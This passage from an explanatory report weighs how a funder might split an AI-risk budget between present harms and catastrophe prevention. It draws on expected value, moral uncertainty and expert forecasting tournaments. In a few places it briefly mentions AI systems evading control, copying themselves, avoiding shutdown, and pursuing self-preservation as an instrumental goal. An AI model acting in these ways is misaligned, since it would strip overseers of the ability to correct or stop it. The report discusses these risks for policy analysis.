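# Dividing AI research funding between present harms and catastrophic risk when experts' probabilities differ by orders of magnitude

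## The problem and an example to work with

Research and policy work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) falls into two broad categories. Present-harm work deals with harms that existing AI systems cause or are about to cause, such as invasions of privacy and biased automated decisions. Catastrophe work is meant to prevent extinction or mass death from more capable AI systems. A foundation or government agency that cares about both has to divide one budget between them. The right split depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is, and informed people's estimates range from below one in a million to above one in three.

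Suppose half of such a funder's advisers put the probability of catastrophe at one in ten and the other half at one in a thousand, a hundredfold difference. They have all read the same papers, and neither half can persuade the other, but the funder still has to award the money this year.

*Optimizing AI Safety Research*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, lists privacy, algorithmic bias and extinction together as safety problems, and treats trade-offs among them as inevitable because money is limited and researchers are too few. Public argument about these trade-offs tends to be cruder. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, for example, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replied that good regulation has to deal with both, and that the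 more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He granted that time and money are finite. His principle is a good reason to take a small probability of catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't give funders the figure they need for how much to spend on catastrophic risk.

Informed people also disagree widely about risks outside AI. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the commission that investigated the accident that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. A target is not quite an estimate, but the two figures still differ by a factor of a thousand, and both groups knew the shuttle well. Further flights could at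 least show which figure was closer, whereas estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be tested by repeated trials.

### Credence, expected value and the next dollar

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. An adviser who thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten has a credence of 10%, or 0.1. In *Moral Uncertainty*, the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) write credences as numbers between zero and one, but add that people need not have precise credences and that their argument does not depend on the exact values. A funder's decision does depend a good deal on the values when experts' credences differ a hundredfold.

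Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. A pension manager would not treat a gamble like this as equivalent to receiving its expected value for certain, because investors dread losing everything. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued that a philanthropist has less reason for that dread, because a foundation whose grant achieves nothing does not go bankrupt as a failed business does. For this reason, he wrote in *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) that his organisation aimed to be risk neutral, meaning that it would accept a large chance of failure for a large enough possible gain.

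The marginal return on a cause is the good done by the next dollar spent on it, which can differ greatly from the importance of the cause as a whole. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with childhood cancer in rich countries, which killed about 7,420. A season of preventive malaria drugs costs between $5 and $6.50 per child, far less than cancer treatment. A grantmaker who wants to save as many children as possible would therefore start with malaria and fund the cheapest opportunities first. As those run out, each further dollar saves fewer children, until a dollar spent on malaria saves no more than a dollar spent on cancer. The grantmaker would then fund both, though the malaria programme would be much larger.

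Economists call that decline diminishing returns, meaning that the marginal return falls as spending on the same thing rises. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, once a funder is giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. He exempted some causes, such as cash transfers to the global poor, where returns decline little because there is nearly always another poor household to pay.

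### Three separate disagreements

The question "How worried should we be about AI?" combines three separate questions about how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much a dollar would change its likelihood. Advisers can agree on any of these and disagree on the others. For example, two advisers may both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, while one expects research to remove a tenth of that risk and the other thinks nobody can do anything useful until the dangerous systems exist. The second adviser would give almost nothing to work on catastrophic risk, despite being just as worried.

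In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) keeps these quantities apart in a short calculation. He estimates that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which implies a value of $10 million on a life. The $100,000 is more than a year's GDP (national income) per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the payment over twenty years gives roughly 5% of GDP a year. The 1% is the likelihood and the $10 million represents the badness. Jones adds that the answer also depends on how effective the spending is, and much of the practical uncertainty is about this effectiveness. If the spending did not reduce the risk, the right amount would be zero at any probability. Price's principle covers only likelihood and badness.

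Jones's full model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considered, even when it places no value on the welfare of future generations. So a case for substantial spending on catastrophic risk can be made without unusual moral views about people who do not yet exist, though it still requires a probability of catastrophe that is not tiny and some confidence that the work helps.

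### Disagreement over facts and disagreement over values

How likely a catastrophe is and how much research can do to prevent it are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer, but how bad it would be is partly a question of value. Two advisers can agree that a catastrophe would kill everyone alive and still disagree about whether the loss of all later generations makes it many times worse.

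Philosophers use more everyday cases to distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about what is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a walker who is unsure whether to pack waterproofs because she does not know the fact of whether it will rain. A diner who wonders whether eating meat is wrong may know everything about how the animal lived and died and still be no closer to an answer. MacAskill and colleagues give a case closer to public spending. A government knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect people. It would make people now alive worse off and, by slowing climate change, make future people better off on balance. The government's members still do not know what they ought to do, because they do not know how to weigh one group against the other.

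Disagreements about values can be as large as any disagreement about probabilities. In 2016 Karnofsky's organisation estimated that a leading malaria charity saved a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against battery cages gained the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. Among donors who accept these figures, one who values the two years equally will conclude that the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while one who thinks chickens do not suffer in a way that matters will conclude that the campaigns do no good.

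The distinction matters because philosophers designed some of the best-known rules for dividing money for cases of moral disagreement. One is the moral parliament in Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), where imaginary delegates represent moral theories in proportion to one's credence in each. Another is to split the money itself in those proportions. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd argues for such a split using the example of a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a moral theory on which global health is by far the best use of the money and 40% in one on which helping future generations is. Lloyd specifies that she knows exactly what each donation would achieve, and he finds it natural for her to divide the money 60 to 40.

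Lloyd does not find the same habit sensible when the uncertainty is about facts. Investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four share funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into shares. The number of funds of each type is no evidence of which investment will do better, so he considers the pattern a bias.

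In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) offer two main reasons for treating moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts. First, a gambler in a casino can multiply each outcome's dollar value by its probability and add up the results, but it is controversial whether rival moral theories share a scale that would allow this. Second, they find it more attractive to look for a good compromise between moral theories than for a good gamble on which is true. MacAskill and colleagues find the contrast less persuasive. By default, they average over moral theories much as one averages over the weather, weighting each theory's verdict by one's credence in it, and they depart from this only where the averaging makes no sense.

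Economists have found a related difficulty in agreements between people. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler imagine two men who both want to fight a duel, each at least 85% sure that he will win. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, yet on the usual view that a unanimous preference should stand, society ought to prefer the duel too. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later argued in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that tastes cannot be wrong, so trade between people with different tastes is fine, whereas trade that rests on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. A budget bargain between the 10% advisers and the 0.1% advisers may likewise please both groups and still rest on an error that better evidence would have removed.

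Actual disputes rarely involve only one kind of disagreement. Karnofsky calls a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor one kind of giving a "worldview", and he describes the uncertainty between worldviews as a mixture of facts, values and method. Method here includes how far to trust a calculation whose inputs are little better than guesses. An adviser might accept 0.1% as the best available estimate and still refuse to move millions of dollars because of it, since it is so uncertain. That is a disagreement about how to make decisions, so more evidence about AI might not settle it.

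### The running example

Comparing rules is much easier with one set of numbers. The budget is $100 million a year. Let x be the amount, in millions of dollars, that goes to present-harm work and y the amount that goes to catastrophe work, so that x + y = 100. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, with all the experts judging the same event over the same period. The good that the budget does is then:

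total good = log x + (p × 100) × log y

With logarithms to base 2, doubling the spending on present-harm work always adds one unit of good, so going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. Doubling the spending on catastrophe work adds p × 100 units, where p is the probability of the catastrophe. The 100 is the stakes ratio, which is how much more catastrophe work would achieve than present-harm work for the same money if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. Half the experts say p is 10% and half say 0.1%.

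| | Experts at 10% | Experts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of present-harm work | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of catastrophe work | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 |

For the first group, catastrophe work counts ten times as much as present-harm work, and for the second group a tenth as much. These weights compare the two at equal levels of spending. They don't determine the split on their own, because the marginal return also depends on how much funding each kind of work already has. At the same weight, the next dollar does five times as much good when added to $10 million as when added to $50 million.

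Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives an argument for the logarithm. It assumes that a research field has about as many problems needing ten units of effort as problems needing a hundred or a thousand, and that harder problems are not on average more valuable. Solving all the problems in one of these classes then takes about ten times as much effort as solving those in the class below, and brings about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds about as much benefit as the last, and so does each doubling. Karnofsky's guess also fits the curve at one point, because going from $10 million to $100 million exactly doubles the total benefit if it is counted from a base of $1 million.

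Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to break down near the beginning or end of a field, and he sets aside fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next. Catastrophe work could be such a field if most of its value came from a single result about controlling very capable systems. Returns may also fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but has used a flatter curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Doubling spending lowers the marginal return by about 23% on that curve and by half on the logarithmic one. A commenter on the post points out that with logarithmic returns, the first dollar spent in an untouched field does infinite good. This assumption alone means that any rule that maximises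 the total above will leave both bodies of work with some funding, however small p is.

Multiplying by p also assumes that a given sum spent on research removes a fixed share of the danger, however large the danger is. A programme that removes a hundredth of it would lower a 10% risk to 9.9% and a 0.1% risk to 0.099%, so it achieves a hundred times as much if the 10% estimate is right. People who put p very high because they think the problem is close to insoluble would reject that assumption.

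All these figures are illustrative, not estimates. The two groups' probabilities are a factor of ten above and below 1%, the probability at which the two bodies of work would count equally. The stakes ratio matters as much as p does. The 0.1% group would weight the two bodies of work equally if the ratio were 1,000, and the 10% group would do so if it were 10.

Everyone in the example accepts the same stakes ratio and the same curve, so they disagree only about a fact. A rule designed for rival moral theories can divide this budget only if the funder treats the two groups of forecasters as if they were two moral theories, and treating them that way needs its own defence.

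## Deciding what the two bodies of work are and where they overlap

Real grants can fit under both x and y, though the running example assigns every dollar to one or the other. A project on how recommendation algorithms spread false medical claims deals with a harm that existing systems already cause, but it could also help a country cope with a far deadlier epidemic. Two funders who pay for the same work could therefore classify it differently and publish very different splits.

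Most people sort the work into "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that these labels conflate four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree.

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems |
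| Extremity | Harms of any size | Only very large harms |

A single definition can use one row for "near-term" and another for "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a guide to AI policy work that defines near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with now, and long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

People then argue past each other. For instance, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that such AI could threaten humanity. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on when such AI arrives. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable work on this risk is today, which a survey about dates can't settle.

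Prunkl and Whittlestone also placed research groups, as they stood in 2020, on the first two dimensions. The AI Now Institute in New York studied the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford looked mostly at the long-term effects of systems at every level of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone's own research covered the medium- and long-term effects of AI with fairly modest capabilities, such as lasting changes in what people expect about privacy. Neither label fits that combination, which they suspect is why researchers neglected it.

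Certainty and extremity are more like motives for choosing a topic. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. People who want to prevent the largest harms usually have to accept that they understand those harms poorly, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension is a major reason the field is divided.

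A funder who separates present-harm work from catastrophe work is sorting by capability and the size of the harm. Leaving time out is sensible because a catastrophe could happen soon. Jones's calculation put the danger within two decades. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimated the probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. Their estimates averaged 12.8% for false or misleading information, which most people would consider a present harm.

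Some work is still hard to classify after sorting by two dimensions. More capable systems might cause harms well short of mass death, such as heavy job losses, and the funder can simply decide which category work on those harms belongs in. Work on existing systems that make a catastrophe more likely is harder to classify.

### Present AI as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Such risks include extinction and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to it, without being one itself. War between great powers is the usual example. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed that AI is already a risk factor.

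One of their causal chains starts with social media and requires no AI system more capable than those of 2022. Recommendation algorithms select posts that keep users engaged, which favours angry and emotional material. Users become more polarised and see more false claims. Their elected representatives find it harder to compromise, and the public loses trust in official advice. When a pandemic comes, fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines, and the disease does more damage.

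Another chain involves rivalry between states. Governments that believe they are in an AI race have a reason to cut corners on safety and avoid coordinating. If this continues until someone builds a system with human-level general intelligence, its builders may deploy it before they can control it. The rivalry could also end in a war with nuclear or biological weapons. Two shorter chains lead from AI surveillance to stable repressive regimes and from malicious use of AI to engineered pathogens.

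All of this is plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't quantify any of the links. They tentatively rank tension between states as the most important research topic because it bears on five of the six sources of risk they consider, while surveillance bears on only one. They call such comparisons speculative at best, and a single strong link could matter more than five weak ones. They also mostly leave aside how AI might reduce the same risks.

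In the running example, p covers only a catastrophe caused by more capable AI. The rivalry chain can end in that catastrophe, but the social media chain ends in a pandemic, so breaking it would save lives without lowering p. A funder who wants to count those lives has to widen the goal to preventing mass death from any cause, and then vaccine research and nuclear arms control become candidates for the same money.

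### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

If present AI is a risk factor, work on present harms helps to prevent catastrophe. Critics of catastrophe work instead see the two as in conflict. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that many researchers on present harms feel that concern about extinction risk draws money, talent and regulators' attention away from their work.

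In his case for regulating both kinds of risk, Price also pointed out that decisions made about AI now can constrain later ones. He saw the shortage of time and money as a reason for tackling both risks together, since narrow specialisation can be inefficient. This is a good argument for working on both, but it doesn't settle the factual question of whether worrying about extinction takes anything away from work on present harms.

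Swoboda and colleagues broke the critics' claim into four supposed effects and found little evidence for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute both the investment and the worry about catastrophic risk to the success of ChatGPT. Legislators also kept addressing present harms. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A few examples can't rule out a modest effect, and the researchers concede that some trade-offs are real. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

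Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with opening text, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

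Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

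| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First test | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger June sample. Only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

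Talking about near harms may be a better way to get people worried about AI than talking about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign groups and think tanks, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and concluded that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

None of this is evidence about funding. Hoes and Gilardi measured the concern of ordinary people who had read five headlines, not the decisions of foundation staff after years of debate. Their participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas every dollar budgeted for a project that only prevents catastrophe is a dollar less for present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction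 in individual minds and leaves open the question of funding and institutional agendas. Swoboda and colleagues mention that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding, but nobody knows what they would have received otherwise.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

A funder's advisers may not need to settle any of this before they approve a grant. Lawyers speak of an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people endorse the same practical step for different reasons and leave the reasons unresolved. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy in cases where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent.

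One adviser may support rules against AI-generated disinformation because false stories damage elections now, and another because a misinformed society would handle a later AI crisis badly. Both may support limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour, one to protect privacy and the other to prevent a future regime from using the technology to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas list other areas of overlap, including military AI and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Bristow and colleagues, who think the picture of two camps is a caricature, point to joint open letters calling for curbs on non-consensual deepfakes and for legal protection of independent AI testers.

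Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can collapse when AI changes and the hidden differences begin to matter. People may also settle on one policy too early, when further argument would have led them all to prefer another. Or they may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. A funder can avoid this last problem fairly easily by asking for agreement on a named project with a budget.

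Advisers can agree that a project is worth funding without agreeing on how much to give it. One who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1% could both approve a disinformation project and disagree just as much as before about the rest of the budget.

It is uncertain how much work could attract this kind of agreement. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that only 9.5% used key terms from both fields. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score about 3,500 papers and classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field. Both studies measure coauthorship and subject matter rather than who benefits from the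 research, and a paper that never mentions fairness can still give a fairness auditor a useful tool.

Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, is the clearest example of overlap. Ethics researchers want automated decisions to make sense to the people they affect, while safety researchers want to inspect a model for dangerous behaviour. Roytburg and Miller see common ground here, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance.

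### Counting a project that serves both aims

Suppose the funder plans to give $50 million to each body of work and then receives a proposal for a $10 million incident-reporting system, where companies and users would record AI failures. The records would help regulators to deal with present harms and might also give early warning of systems that evade control. Say that the system would do as much for present harms as $6 million of ordinary grants, and as much against catastrophe as $8 million of ordinary grants. (These figures are invented.)

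Buying the same benefits separately would cost $14 million, so the joint project saves $4 million. The funder can pay for it, cut other present-harm grants to $44 million and other catastrophe grants to $42 million, and achieve exactly what the original plan would have achieved:

44 + 42 + 10 = 96

The funder counts the benefits under both programmes but records the cost only once. If each programme entered the full $10 million in its own accounts, the published totals would be $54 million and $52 million, adding up to $106 million, although the funder spent only $96 million.

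Separate programmes can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a $10 million project is worth $6 million to the present-harm team and $8 million to the catastrophe team. Each team, considering the full cost alone, turns it down. If the first team instead paid $4 million and the second $6 million, each would gain $2 million, and the accounts would correctly show $48 million on each side.

This calculation doesn't use the probability of catastrophe, so advisers who put it at 10% and at 0.1% should both want the project, provided that the original plan gave at least $6 million to present-harm work and $8 million to catastrophe work. They might still disagree about the $8 million the project is worth to catastrophe work. An adviser who thinks that failures of today's chatbots reveal nothing about later systems would put that value at zero, and would then be paying $10 million for $6 million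 of benefit. A $10 million project that merely sounds joint would also fail this test if it were worth $3 million to one side and $5 million to the other, because separate grants would achieve as much for $8 million.

The same accounts can include risk factors and crowding out. A $10 million grant to help prevent an AI arms race might be credited with $10 million for present benefits and another $1 million for reducing catastrophic risk. A $10 million publicity campaign about extinction might be credited with $10 million for reducing catastrophic risk, minus a deduction for any damage to work on present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the deduction for lost public concern would be small, but don't include an estimate of lost funding.

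## Finding out how far the probabilities differ

The running example uses round numbers, 10% and 0.1%, but informed people do disagree by that much and more. Several research projects since 2022 have tried to measure the gap. They covered different events, from human extinction down to an accident that kills 50 people, so their figures can look contradictory when they aren't.

### The 2022 tournament

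The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on questions about the next year or two. Participants read background material, wrote down their reasons and argued in teams. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' answers, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

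One question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median answers were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | about 37 | about 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' probabilities is largest for 2030, the nearest date. Both groups thought extinction by then was very unlikely, but two very small probabilities can still differ by a large factor.

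The eightfold gap between the medians for 2100 is much smaller than the hundredfold gap in the running example, but individual estimates differ far more than the medians do. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. In the two groups combined, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers run from about one in a million to 37%. The smallest figures probably shouldn't be taken literally, since someone who enters one in a billion may only mean "negligible".

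People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, and have little to do with AI.

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

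Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and another had wanted video calls. The institute's next project gave people a much better chance to talk.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours in online discussion and on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

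The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their forecasts. The final medians are about 170 times apart, a slightly wider gap than in the running example. The institute had picked people because they disagreed, so the figure describes two committed camps rather than experts in general.

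Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics in the collaboration did the reading and still ended up near one in a thousand, which is evidence against the popular explanation that sceptics have not read the literature. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. In that survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name of this prediction, which is that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. But only a tenth of the people contacted replied, and the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read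 about it.

The participants also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. A funder whose advisers disagree this much can't expect them to agree by the end of the decade.

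Their expectations for the more distant future explain more. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But the median concerned participant expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this to happen in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years.

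The groups nearly agree partly because the thousand-year question counted large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. They may still disagree widely about extinction alone. The dates also matter for the budget, because a sceptic who expects the danger in the 2400s can take it seriously and still think that people in the 2300s should pay for most of the work.

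The two groups' forecasts reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. One commenter on the institute's post took the sceptics' refusal to change their forecasts as a strong sign that the case for high risk is weak, on the grounds that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to argue at length, while the other side can just cite the precedent. Both points seem partly right, but neither yields a probability.

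Public debate shows a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Guests often left their values unstated and the language models had to infer them, so the method could miss some moral disagreement. Still, the results support treating the gap between the 10% advisers and the 0.1% advisers as a disagreement about what will happen and why, not about values.

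### Extinction, mass death and smaller disasters

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute started in 2025. It regularly surveys several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The May and June 2026 survey covered catastrophic risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers. The table compares the experts' forecasts with those from the tournament.

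| Event | Asked in | Period | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 2022 | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2022 | By 2100 | 12% |
| The same, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2026 | By 2100 | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 2026 | By 2100 | 10% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2026 | By 2050 | 62% |

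In 2022 the AI experts thought the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, were four times as likely as extinction. The fall from 12% to 10% or 2% doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel consists of different people and was asked about two specific scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

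The 62% is a forecast of something much more ordinary. The panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and either could happen with systems much like today's. Many funders would count preventing a power failure that kills 50 people as present-harm work, so the 62% can't be used as p in the running example.

The word "catastrophic" has caused some confusion here. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the survey of 272 experts that put false or misleading information at 12.8%. Those experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, which could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage or something like the collapse of democratic norms. The panel's experts put the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 at 0.08% if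 progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The two surveys may not disagree at all, because they asked about different outcomes.

In the running example, a p of 2% would give catastrophe work twice the weight of present-harm work, and a p of 10% would give it ten times the weight. But the stakes ratio of 100 has to describe the same event as p. If the 10% is the probability that a tenth of humanity dies, multiplying it by a stakes ratio calculated for extinction would overstate the value of catastrophe work.

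Choosing between 2% and 10% requires a probability of rapid progress, which the panel has had trouble supplying. Its first report, in 2025, gave 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objected that respondents could choose from only three descriptions of the world in 2030. Another critic noticed that the question had asked people to predict how the panel itself would later classify the progress, which is not quite the same as asking for the probability of the scenario. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* in response.

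The panel's members also disagree with each other. In its early surveys, experts in the top quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while those in the bottom quarter gave 30%.

Experts have raised their expectations of AI since 2025, but the clearest evidence of this is about AI's impact on society, not its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of a technology's impact, where electricity would score 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A higher score could reflect either great benefits or great harm, and most experts and superforecasters expected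 AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

### How wording and selection change the answers

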